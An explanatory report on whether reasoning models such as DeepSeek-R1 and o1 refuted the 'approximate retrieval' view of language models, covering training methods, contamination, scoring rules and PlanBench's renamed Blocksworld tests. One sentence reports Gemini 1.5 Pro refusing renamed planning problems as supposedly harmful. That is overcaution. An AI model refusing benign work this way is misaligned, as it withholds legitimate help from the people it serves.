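# Did Reasoning Models Refute the Approximate Retrieval View of Language Models? The Record from 2023 to 2026

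## The approximate retrieval view and the models it was meant to describe

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. According to the approximate retrieval view, the model answers questions by rebuilding and blending patterns from the text it learned from, not by looking answers up exactly or working them out. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose background is in automated planning, set out the view in September 2023 in a post on the blog of Communications of the ACM. François Chollet, the engineer who designed the ARC abstraction puzzles, published a related account about a month later.

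Kambhampati and Chollet were writing about models of the GPT-4 generation. In late 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which get further training on problems with checkable answers and write long stretches of text before they answer. These models did far better than their predecessors on several of the tasks the two men had used to illustrate the limits of retrieval. Whether that success counts against the view depends on what exactly the view was and how far reasoning models differ from the models it was meant to describe.

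### Next-token prediction

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), introduces language models with an unfinished sentence about how beautiful the water of Walden Pond is. A reader expects the next word to be "blue", "green" or "clear", not "refrigerator". To predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the tokens so far, written P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

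The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They do not write rules of logic or arithmetic into the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model discussed below, has 671 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

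Older language models did the same job by counting. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n−1 words before it, using the frequency of each continuation in some corpus. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls modern models "n-gram models on steroids" and works out that GPT-3.5 is roughly a 3,001-gram model. The comparison describes the task accurately but explains little about the method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts 3,000 tokens long has more than 14,000 digits. A corpus of a few trillion tokens contains almost none of them, so a counting model would have no frequencies to use. The network must produce sensible probabilities for a context that has never occurred before, and the dispute is about how it does so.

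### Two accounts of retrieval

Kambhampati describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" ("universal", apparently, because the training text covers nearly everything people have put online). Unlike a database, which returns exact copies of its records, a language model stores no records and reconstructs a completion word by word. Each word has some probability of differing from the original, so the model cannot guarantee an exact copy even of a passage from its training text. For the same reason, it can combine pieces of different passages into sentences that nobody has written before. Kambhampati attributes both the creativity people admire in these models and their hallucinations, or fluent falsehoods, to this mixing. His view predicts new-looking text, so such text is not evidence against it.

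He also compares the model to an external "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's label for fast, intuitive judgement, which he contrasted with the slow, deliberate thought of System 2. For Kambhampati, a language model is a giant shared memory that supplies quick associations to everyone, with no assurance that they are true. Planning and reasoning belong to System 2 because they often require search or inference, and harder problems need more of it. In slides for an April 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, he pointed out that a language model takes constant time per token, so it responds as quickly to an undecidable question, one that no algorithm can settle in general, as to a trivial one. He concluded that its responses must be guesses.

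But constant time per token limits the work behind an answer only if the number of tokens is also limited. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers has run its network a thousand times as often as one that writes ten, and each run uses the results of the earlier ones. In the same slides, Kambhampati dismissed a version of this idea that uses little extra computation, remarking that asking a model to "pause" changes nothing. Reasoning models apply the idea with much more computation.

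Kambhampati grants that spotting patterns is useful and that good mathematicians do it, but he counts a shortcut as reasoning only when the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is right. His example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. A good answer from the first candidates to hear it may have shown something about their analytical skill, but the same answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

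Chollet's account begins instead with word2vec, a small model that researchers at Google built in 2013. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet (2023) recalls that the researchers were surprised to find they could take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and land close to "queen". They had not trained the model to do this, yet a single vector worked as a function from male nouns to female ones. Chollet proposes that large language models contain millions of functions of the same general kind but far more complex, which he calls vector programs. A prompt then works like a search query. When a user asks for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select a program, and the poem and the name Shakespeare are its inputs. The space of programs is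 continuous, so there are more programs between any two, and a small change of wording retrieves a slightly different one. Users can therefore get results that were not in the training data, though some of them are wrong.

Both accounts hold that a prompt retrieves something stored during training, but they disagree about what is stored. For Kambhampati it is mostly text, or the statistical patterns of text. For Chollet it also includes procedures, and may consist mainly of them, and a procedure can handle inputs nobody has seen before. A stored program for rewriting text, for example, can be applied to a new poem without special difficulty. Chollet's view therefore allows models to do more, and a correct answer on a new instance of a familiar kind of problem is hardly any evidence against it.

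Chollet and Kambhampati also disagree about what would go beyond retrieval. Chollet restated his view in December 2024 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, an analysis of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He described older models as working by "memorize, fetch, apply". He wrote that this method can reach any level of skill at any task given suitable training data, but cannot handle real novelty. To handle novelty, he argued, a system has to recombine the functions it has into a new program when it meets the task. Kambhampati's test is whether an answer comes with a guarantee of correctness, and he cares less about where its parts came from.

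A system could therefore pass Chollet's test and fail Kambhampati's, and o3, as Chollet described it, was such a system. He wrote that o3 fixed the older models' inability to recombine knowledge, but that its "programs" were passages of natural language, which another model had to evaluate without being able to run them and check the result. Someone with Kambhampati's concerns would say that o3 lacked a sound check. Chollet said his account of how o3 worked inside was speculation, and in 2023 he had offered the program database as one useful mental model among several. Neither man had identified the store he described inside an actual network.

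### Three commitments

Under the one name, approximate retrieval, people run together three claims that need separate treatment.

The approximate retrieval view combines three claims. The first is that language models produce their answers by rebuilding and blending patterns from training text. The second is that their accuracy depends on how much a problem overlaps with the training data, so they do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones of equal difficulty. The third, which made the view famous, is that these models cannot plan or reason by themselves at all.

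All three claims appear in Kambhampati's 2024 essay. The definition above is the mechanism claim. He relies on the overlap claim when he tests GPT-4 on planning problems with the actions and objects renamed but the logic unchanged, since renaming should hamper retrieval but not planning. He is fairly cautious about limits, saying that he has found no compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, say more bluntly that models that generate text token by token "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

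None of the claims strictly implies another. Even if the mechanism claim is true, how accuracy varies depends on what the model blends. Changing the names in a problem should greatly reduce accuracy if the model blends literal phrases, but might barely affect it if the model blends abstract procedures. A finding that accuracy follows overlap doesn't establish the mechanism either, because people who unquestionably reason also do better on the kinds of problem they have practised. The limit claim needs a further premise, that no amount of blending can amount to planning. Chollet's remark that retrieval can reach any level of skill with the right training data shows that this premise is contestable, at least for anyone who measures planning by its results.

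The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A model that reliably produces correct plans for new problems without outside help would refute the limit claim as *Position* words it. Testing the overlap claim requires controlled comparisons that vary how familiar the problems are while holding difficulty fixed. Most of the argument since 2024 has consisted of test scores, which bear only indirectly on the mechanism claim, because a rich enough store could produce almost any score and a proponent can always suggest that the store was richer than critics supposed.

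### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

The companies behind the best-known reasoning models keep the models' inner workings secret, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes. DeepSeek is an exception. It released its model R1 in January 2025 and described the training in some detail, first in a preprint and then in a peer-reviewed article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The description below applies to R1 and probably, in broad terms, to other companies' models, though their details may well differ.

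R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained network that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Its developers trained it on plain web pages and e-books. According to the preprint, this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore a large volume of worked reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 therefore did not learn the form of a step-by-step solution from scratch.

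The team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from this network by reinforcement learning, a method that raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The team used a fixed prompt with instructions to write out the reasoning and then a separately marked answer. The model produced 16 complete outputs for each question. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and awarded a point for a correct result. It also rewarded outputs in the required layout. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Because answers had to be checked automatically, the team left out proofs and used only maths questions whose answer was a number, an expression or an equation. The data that the preprint describes contains 26,000 of these questions.

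The update rule compares each output with the others for the same question. If output i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the layout reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct outputs more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, with limits on how far any one step can move the model. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring any of them. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) emphasize in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that the method can only strengthen solutions that the pretrained network already produces at least occasionally.

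Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also grew much longer and began to include passages that reconsider an earlier step or try another approach. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the model's own adaptation. That is somewhat overstated, since they also report that both length and accuracy jumped when they doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, about four-fifths of the way through training. Still, the reward did not explicitly favor long answers, and outputs had been growing longer well before that change.

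R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so the team added several stages of training to produce R1: a small set of rewritten examples, a further round of reinforcement learning, ordinary training on selected outputs, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness. The first-person voice that users of R1 see ("I need to check this") comes largely from the rewritten examples, in which human annotators had recast the reasoning in a conversational style. The preprint warns readers not to take that voice as a sign of human-like intelligence. The voice also seems to have done little for R1's mathematics. The version trained on the rewritten examples fell to 59.0% on the same contest, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero.

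### Intermediate tokens, and what changed

The text that a model writes before its final answer is most commonly called a "chain of thought". "Intermediate tokens" is the neutral name, since it leaves open whether the text is reasoning. Each intermediate token joins the input for every later token, including those of the answer, and so can change their probabilities. Researchers disagree about how the text helps. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that it works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, by making the right material easier to retrieve. *State over Tokens*, by Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, treats the tokens as stored results of a computation, useful to the model even where they are a poor explanation for a human reader.

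Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, found evidence for both sides. Intermediate tokens improved models' recall of simple facts that need no step-by-step solution. This was partly because the models wrote down related facts that primed the right one, which is close to what Kambhampati describes, and partly because the extra tokens gave them room for computation that does not appear in the text.

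R1 has the same architecture as the network it started from and produces each token, intermediate or final, in the same way. It also answers without a verifier, because the answer-checking program was used only in training. Some other systems sample many answers and select among them, which makes them a different kind of system to test. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that R1 is still a language model in the ordinary sense, with a different probability distribution over text. They reject the idea that its variable output length is a new kind of computation, because ChatGPT's answers also varied in length from the start.

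That seems right about the architecture but too hasty about the effects of training. Pretraining rewards a network for matching what people wrote, while the reinforcement stage rewards it for reaching a correct answer, whatever text it writes along the way. The 2024 slides described a model's completions as coming from the same distribution as its training text, a description that needs adjusting after 10,400 steps of selection for correctness. Kambhampati and colleagues adjust it by proposing that training compiles the checker's verdicts into the model. In April 2025 they wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

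## Turning the view into claims that can be scored

An account of how a model produces its answers does not by itself predict which problems the model will get wrong. Kambhampati and Chollet added premises to make their predictions, and they stated some of these more explicitly than others. So when a reasoning model succeeds where they expected failure, the success may count against their account of the mechanism or only against one of the added premises.

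### From mechanism to prediction

Take the mechanism claim, that models answer by blending stored patterns, and call it M. To get from M to "the model will fail at task X", a proponent needs three more premises:

- S (search): X requires search or a new combination of steps, and blending provides neither.
- D (distance): neither the answer to X nor a procedure for finding it lies close to anything the model has stored.
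- N (no supply): no extra training, tool, prompt or human helper provides what the model lacks.

If M, S, D and N are all true, the model should fail at X. If it succeeds, at least one of them is false, but the success alone does not show which.

All three additions appear in Kambhampati's argument about planning. He observes that a planner must know its domain (which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes) and assemble actions into a sequence that will run. Assembly is hard because steps interfere with one another. In Blocks World, a standard test domain, the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement. If the goal is A on B and B on C, a planner that starts by putting A on B will have to take it off again, because B cannot move with A on top. Kambhampati grants that language models are good sources of domain knowledge but denies that they can do the assembly. Kambhampati,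 Valmeekam, Guan and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the same paper as *Position*. When they relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered, models guessed workable plans more often.

The distance premise matters because, as Kambhampati allows, a model can skip the assembly if its training text contained a case that closely matches the problem. Chollet gave an example of this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. According to Chollet, language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but would fail with a shift of nine, although nine is no harder for anyone who knows the general method.

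Kambhampati defends the no-supply premise by considering the kinds of help a model might get. He expects that fine-tuning, here further training on planning problems and their solutions, could well improve a model's guesses, but he thinks it would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. He compares a person who repeatedly prompts a model until it gets the plan right to the questioners of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answers. If an external verifier rejects bad plans until a good one appears, the guarantee that the plan is correct comes from the verifier.

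Kambhampati's treatment of fine-tuning makes the view hard to refute. If a model becomes accurate after training on planning problems, he can say the training brought the answers closer, so D is false and the result does not count against M. He can say the same about reasoning models, because their developers trained them on many problems with checkable answers.

Each later success gives a proponent somewhat different options. When a reasoning model solves renamed planning problems, literal recall is an unlikely explanation, so the proponent has to give up M, say that the training supplied the ability (not N), or suppose that the training data included renamed problems (not D). A high score on ARC could mean that developers trained on similar puzzles (not D) or that software around the model did the searching (not N). If neither is true, the score counts against M by Chollet's own standard,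 because he told Patel that a solver with only basic knowledge would be building new programs from two or three examples.

Contest mathematics is weaker evidence against M. Chollet said that a finite stock of memorized reasoning patterns is enough for the usual reasoning benchmarks, so in his view they never satisfied S. Nobody had written down the answer to an open problem, so a model that solves one cannot have copied the answer from its training text, though every technique in the proof may have appeared there. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported that systems were still mostly rehashing known techniques, but that mathematicians had begun to notice glimpses of original thought.

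### What the proponents claimed

Kambhampati's 2023 post on the blog of Communications of the ACM and the journal version of March 2024 share most of their text, but he changed some wording that affects the score. In the post, he asked whether models can "actually do reasoning", then changed this in the journal version to "principled reasoning", which is a stricter standard. He also described chain-of-thought prompting in the post as a human repeatedly prompting the model, which does not fit reasoning models, and he dropped that description from the journal version.

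The claim that models "cannot, by themselves" plan or check their own work comes from the February 2024 paper with Valmeekam, which the group later revised to include tests of GPT-4o. The group based "cannot" on measured failure rates. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 12% of their problems on average, so "cannot" allows for occasional success, which they regard as lucky guessing.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues separately argue that there is no reason to expect a model to critique its own answers usefully unless developers also train it on "corrections data", meaning examples of errors and their repair. Many researchers had hoped that models could correct their own mistakes because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues reply that the difficulty of a problem is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers. They infer that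 a model cannot improve itself by writing, criticizing and then learning from its own solutions. DeepSeek's training of R1 does not contradict this, because a separate program checked the answers.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 11 June 2024, Patel asked Chollet whether language models would be on track to artificial general intelligence if the biggest model available in a year scored 80% on ARC. Chollet doubted that an LLM would reach 80% within a year, and added that if one did, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved". If the model had trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles, its training data would overlap with the test, and he would still call the result memorization. Later in the interview he said that he wanted to see 80% from a model that had learned only core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, counting and physics that a small child has.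 He then relaxed this to a model whose training did not explicitly try to anticipate the test. If a model managed that, he said, we would "quite possibly" be on track.

Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with Chollet, made a different prediction in the same interview. He expected ARC to take years to solve, but he was talking about a contest with open-source entries, limited hardware and an 85% target.

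There is less evidence that the view includes a claim about original mathematics. Neither Kambhampati, in his two essays, nor Chollet, in his interview, predicted that a language model would never prove a new theorem. Patel said that the models of the day would not come up with theorems as the smartest humans do, and he attributed this to their size.

The mathematician Keith Devlin made a claim of this kind in *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, a column dated 5 March 2024 on Math Values, a blog of the Mathematical Association of America. He endorses the phrase "stochastic parrot", the linguist Emily Bender's label for systems that string words together without regard to meaning. He argues that people acquire mathematical concepts by abstracting from the world step by step, while a language model handles only the text at the end of that process. He concludes that parts of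 mathematical discovery are beyond such models and suggests the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, as a possible example. But he concedes that nobody can prove a universal negative, and he thinks a model might produce an original result by noticing a pattern in the literature that people had missed.

| Speaker and date | Claim | System named | Bar | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
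| Kambhampati, September 2023 and March 2024 | "nothing in our studies showed that GPT4 is capable of generating executable plans autonomously" | GPT-4 here; "LLMs" in his conclusion | Plans that run and reach the goal, without help; no number | Speaks only of what he has read, verified or done; fine-tuning may improve guesses |
| Kambhampati, same texts | Renaming actions and objects hurts a model that retrieves, but not a planner | GPT-4 | A large drop in accuracy on renamed problems | Calls renaming one way of checking |
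| Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, February 2024, later revised | Models "cannot, by themselves, do planning" | "auto-regressive LLMs", with tests up to GPT-4o | Correct plans with no verifier or human in the loop; no number | Elsewhere only "unlikely"; a footnote sets step-by-step training apart |
| Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, same paper | Models cannot verify their own answers or improve by self-criticism | "auto-regressive LLMs" | Self-criticism that beats the first attempt | Exception for models trained on corrections |
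| Chollet to Patel, 11 June 2024 | "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80% in a year" | "an LLM", in reply to a question about the biggest model | 80% on ARC by 11 June 2025 | It may happen; ARC may have flaws; the method matters |
| Devlin, 5 March 2024 | An original result from a model is "not impossible (though perhaps highly unlikely)" | LLMs; one heading adds "AI in general" | A new mathematical result; no date | Offers only prima facie evidence |

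Other people have overstated or simplified the proponents' claims. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay critical of the skeptics, says they assert that models retrieve things from a massive look-up table, which Kambhampati's definition of approximate retrieval rules out. The question *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away from AGI?* says Chollet believes that scaling up language models "will go nowhere" and that they are "just simply information retrieval databases". He did call them interpolative databases, but he also told Patel that models clearly generalize to some degree. He expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, though not to lead to general intelligence. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* extends his doubts about language models on ARC to "LLM-based" approaches in general, which is too broad because he expected the winning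 solution to combine a language model with a search over programs.

### Whether "LLM" covers a reasoning model

Kambhampati, Chollet and Devlin made these claims before any company had released a reasoning model. A defender can say that reasoning models are a new kind of system and that the claims were never about them.

One reason to include reasoning models in the class is that R1 still writes one token at a time and without a verifier, which makes it an auto-regressive language model in the sense that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues used. Kambhampati also holds that a fine-tuned language model still retrieves, so by his account extra training alone does not take a model out of the class.

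Chollet was answering a question about a model that did not yet exist, but Patel described to him something close to the method later used. Patel said friends of his expected developers to use reinforcement learning to favor lines of reasoning that end in correct answers, and thought this would be fairly easy. Chollet replied that it was an empirical question, but his intuition was that this would be "the very hard and unobvious part". He did not exempt such a model from his doubt.

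The case against including reasoning models rests on the arguments for the claims. One of these was Kambhampati's argument from constant time per token. In a footnote, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues told readers who were thinking of chain-of-thought prompts or step-by-step training that this amounts to "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training". This suggests that they did not mean the argument to cover models with that training. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar premise. In an interview in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he said that language models take a fixed number of computational steps, while reasoning takes a variable number and involves search. He concluded that such models cannot reason on any reasonable definition and cannot plan hierarchically, in a Financial Times interview of May 2024 quoted in Slashdot's *Meta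 AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. His premise does not describe reasoning models, whose output varies greatly in length.

Chollet also made a distinction that could exempt reasoning models from the view. He described ordinary use of a language model as static inference, in which the user prompts a frozen model and it learns nothing from the task. He contrasted this with the work of Jack Cole, who had one of the best ARC scores at the time and fine-tuned a small model separately on each test puzzle. Without that step, Chollet said, the score fell to 1% or 2%. A reasoning model falls between the two, since its parameters stay frozen while it writes but its own text keeps changing its input. If it also searches over many attempts, as Chollet later supposed o3 did, it is further from static inference.

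The wording of each claim mostly determines which systems it covers. The claim about "auto-regressive LLMs" working "by themselves" covers a reasoning model that writes a single stream of text and uses no tools. The footnote weakens the argument for that claim, but the group did not add an exception to the claim itself. The claim does not cover a system that runs code or uses a separate evaluator to choose among many attempts. Chollet's doubt covers any language model available by June 2025, subject to his condition about method, and Devlin's heading covers all AI. In his 2023 statement, Kambhampati was reporting what his group had found, so a later model cannot falsify it and can only show that the evidence has changed.

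### Contamination

If the test problems were in a model's training data, D is false and a correct answer is weak evidence about M. This problem grows with the amount of training text. Kambhampati points out that language models, unlike people, have no other activities to limit how much they prepare for a test.

ARC's public puzzles are files on GitHub, and Chollet told Patel there was no question that language models had trained on them, because developers train on GitHub. Knoop said any score on the public set needs a caveat for this reason. A private set avoids direct leaks but protects less against training on similar puzzles. Chollet described how someone could write hundreds of thousands of ARC puzzles by hand, use a program to expand them into hundreds of millions, and so cover much of the hidden test without seeing it. Cole's model, which reached about 35%, had trained on millions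 of generated puzzles. Chollet also admitted that some ARC tasks repeat one another and that some may resemble things already online.

Testers can measure contamination by writing a fresh version of a test and comparing scores. Patel said the company Scale did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models did markedly worse on the new questions, evidently because they had overfitted to the old ones, while the leading Claude and GPT models did about as well on both. Suspicion of contamination is therefore right about some models and wrong about others, and testers can find out which only by making this kind of comparison.

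Without some rule about evidence, a proponent of the view can explain every outcome, calling success on a familiar problem recall and failure faulty recall. A reasonable rule makes the burden of proof depend on whether the model could have seen the problems in training. If the problems were public before training ended, a high score does not count against the view unless the model also does well on fresh ones. If the testers kept the problems private, wrote them after the model was finished or generated them at random, a high score does count against the view unless there is specific evidence that the model trained on similar problems. General suspicion is not enough, because companies rarely publish their training data and the suspicion would rule out every score.

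### Rules and verdicts

Besides contamination, scoring a claim requires four facts about a result: whether it met the bar, when, with what tools, and who checked it.

Chollet set a bar of 80%. Kambhampati set none, so this report sets it at more than half of the problems in a test of the kind his group used, including the renamed version. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Conventional planning software easily solves such problems, so a model that solved 55% would be a poor planner. But "cannot" is a strong word, and lucky guessing does not explain how a model could solve most of the renamed problems.

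Dates matter only where the speaker gave one. A system that first reached 80% on ARC in July 2025 would not refute Chollet's claim, because the result would come after the date he gave. Kambhampati and Devlin gave no end date, so any later model within the scope of their claims counts.

Whether a result achieved with tools can refute a claim depends on the claim. Chollet told Patel that giving a model a code interpreter was legitimate, and that cheating meant trying to anticipate the test. In Kambhampati's view, a model that runs a planning program or a plan checker is no longer planning by itself. His questions about prompting also apply to a harness: whether a person or a program sends the model back to try again, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem. A result from a model with a Python interpreter may therefore refute Chollet's claim but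 not Kambhampati's.

A developer's report about its own model is weaker evidence than a test run by the organization that holds the hidden problems, or a replication by outsiders. In mathematics, experts or proof-checking software have to verify the argument.

Each claim then receives one of these verdicts:

- Failed: a system within the scope of the claim met the bar in time, with permitted tools, adequate control of contamination and a check by someone other than its developer.
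- Held: people tested systems within the scope of the claim under those conditions, and the systems fell short.
- Held only on a narrower reading: systems met the bar on the natural reading of the claim, but the claim survives on a stricter one, for example if "LLM" means a base language model or "planning" requires a guarantee of correctness. The stricter reading needs some basis in what the speaker had said before the result came in.
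- Untested: nobody has run a suitable test, or the claim has not yet come due.

If a result meets the threshold but has not been properly checked, the verdict is provisional. Some claims will stay untested for a long time. In June 2024 Chollet predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, which nobody can score before June 2029. Devlin's suggestion about the Riemann Hypothesis is even harder to score, because he offered it as a problem that people can solve and AI cannot, and so far people have not solved it either.

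## Renamed planning problems as a test of recall, 2022 to 2024

Kambhampati's group tested the overlap claim by giving models planning problems, then the same problems with the names changed. Base language models failed almost all the renamed problems, and the group relied heavily on this result to argue that such models retrieve. In September 2024 it gave the same test to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved about half of the renamed problems.

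### A planning problem worked by hand

In classical planning, the simplest kind that planning researchers study, a problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, write this as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The domain lists the possible kinds of fact and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Action a can run in state s only if s contains all the preconditions of a, and it then produces the state

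s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action makes false and true. A plan is a sequence of actions, each of which can run when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing the goal. Because nothing is random or hidden, a short program can check any proposed plan by applying the formula once per action.

Blocksworld has five kinds of fact: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing is on top of it and it is not in the hand), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. It has four actions:

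- Pick up x: x must be clear and on the table, and the hand empty. Afterwards the hand holds x and those three facts are false.
- Put down x: the hand must hold x. Afterwards x is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty.
- Stack x on y: the hand must hold x, and y must be clear. Afterwards x is on y and clear, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear.
- Unstack x from y: x must be on y and clear, and the hand empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, y is clear, and the three required facts are false.

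Suppose C is on A, B is on the table by itself, and the goal is again A on B and B on C. Putting A on B first is a mistake, as before, and putting B on C first leaves A at the bottom of the tower. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. All three blocks have to move, and each move takes two actions, so no plan has fewer than six actions. The table shows this plan in both the original and the renamed version of the problem.

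| Step | Blocksworld action | Facts afterwards | Mystery action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty | |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Holding C; A and B on the table and clear | Feast object c from object a |
| 2 | Put down C | All three on the table and clear; hand empty | Succumb object c |
| 3 | Pick up B | Holding B; A and C on the table and clear | Attack object b |
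| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty | Overcome object b from object c |
| 5 | Pick up A | Holding A; B on C; C on the table; B clear | Attack object a |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; hand empty | Overcome object a from object b |

A computer can easily solve problems of this size by checking every state. Three blocks allow only 22 states, counting those with a block in the hand, and five blocks allow 866.

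### The same problem in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld replaces "on the table" with "planet", "clear" with "province", "the hand is empty" with "harmony", "holding" with "pain" and "on" with "craves". At the start of the problem above, object c craves object a, planet and province are true of various objects, and harmony is true. The goal is for object a to crave object b and object b to crave object c. The prompt gives all the preconditions and effects in the new words, so a patient reader can find the plan without realizing that the objects are blocks.

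The planning researcher Drew McDermott introduced disguises of this kind to the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs worked on any domain. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models, using both "deceptive" disguises, which are real words with unrelated meanings, as above, and "randomized" ones, which are meaningless strings of letters and digits. Other researchers have since adopted the test. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares it to the wug test, in which linguists ask children for the plural of an invented word to see whether they have learned a rule or only memorized examples.

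### Base models on PlanBench

PlanBench's Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which need 2 to 16 steps to solve. A program generates the problems and translates them into English. The model writes a plan, a second program translates it into formal notation, and a plan validator checks it, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible. The group regarded reliance on such judgments as a weakness of earlier claims about planning by language models.

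With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 plain problems (34.3%), 26 of the deceptively renamed ones (4.3%) and 12 of the randomized ones (2%). With no example (zero-shot), it solved 210, 1 and 0. Showing GPT-4 how to write out the state after every action raised its score on the deceptive version to 54 and left the plain score almost unchanged at 214.

The group stated its interpretation more firmly as these results came in. In February 2023, when they had tested only GPT-3, InstructGPT-3 and the open model BLOOM, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that models "might not be reasoning at an abstract level". Later that year, after testing GPT-4, they wrote that the results "strongly suggest" pattern matching rather than reasoning, "which should be robust to name change".

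Newer base models improved only on the plain problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported results for ten of them. The best, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 376 plain problems without an example (62.6%) but only 5 renamed ones. None of the ten reached 5% on the renamed set with or without an example, though Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score there because it refused to answer, claiming a reply would be harmful. By then the best plain score was nearly double GPT-4's, while the best renamed score had barely changed, as the overlap claim predicts.

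### What a drop in accuracy can show

The argument from obfuscation has four steps:

1. Renaming leaves the rules of a problem unchanged, so a system that plans from the stated rules does equally well on both versions.
2. Language models do much worse on the renamed version.
3. Their success on the plain version therefore depends on the words as well as the rules.
4. That dependence is recall of stored patterns, and the models are not planning.

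Renaming makes no difference to conventional planning software, but PlanBench's two prompts differ in more than their vocabulary. The plain prompt explains the rules in ordinary sentences and says what "clear" means, whereas the Mystery prompt lists facts that must be true or false before and after each action. The Mystery prompt also describes stacking oddly, saying that one object overcomes another object "from" it. When the names are random strings, a model also has to copy 16 characters exactly for each name. Some of the drop could therefore come from clumsy prompts.

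*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) made a tighter comparison by keeping the Blocksworld problems fixed and renaming an increasing share of the predicates, the words for facts. The success rate of the language model it tested fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that could not run. Wording therefore affected performance even though the structure of the problems stayed the same. But the drop was much smaller than the collapse on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the problems more heavily.

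People would probably do worse on renamed problems too. Psychologists have found that far more people solve the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, when the rule concerns under-age drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers. This shows that people use meaning when they reason, but not that they cannot reason. In the group's human study, each of 50 participants received one plain Blocksworld problem, and 39 of them (78%) produced a valid plan. Nobody received a renamed problem, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4's 26 out of 600.

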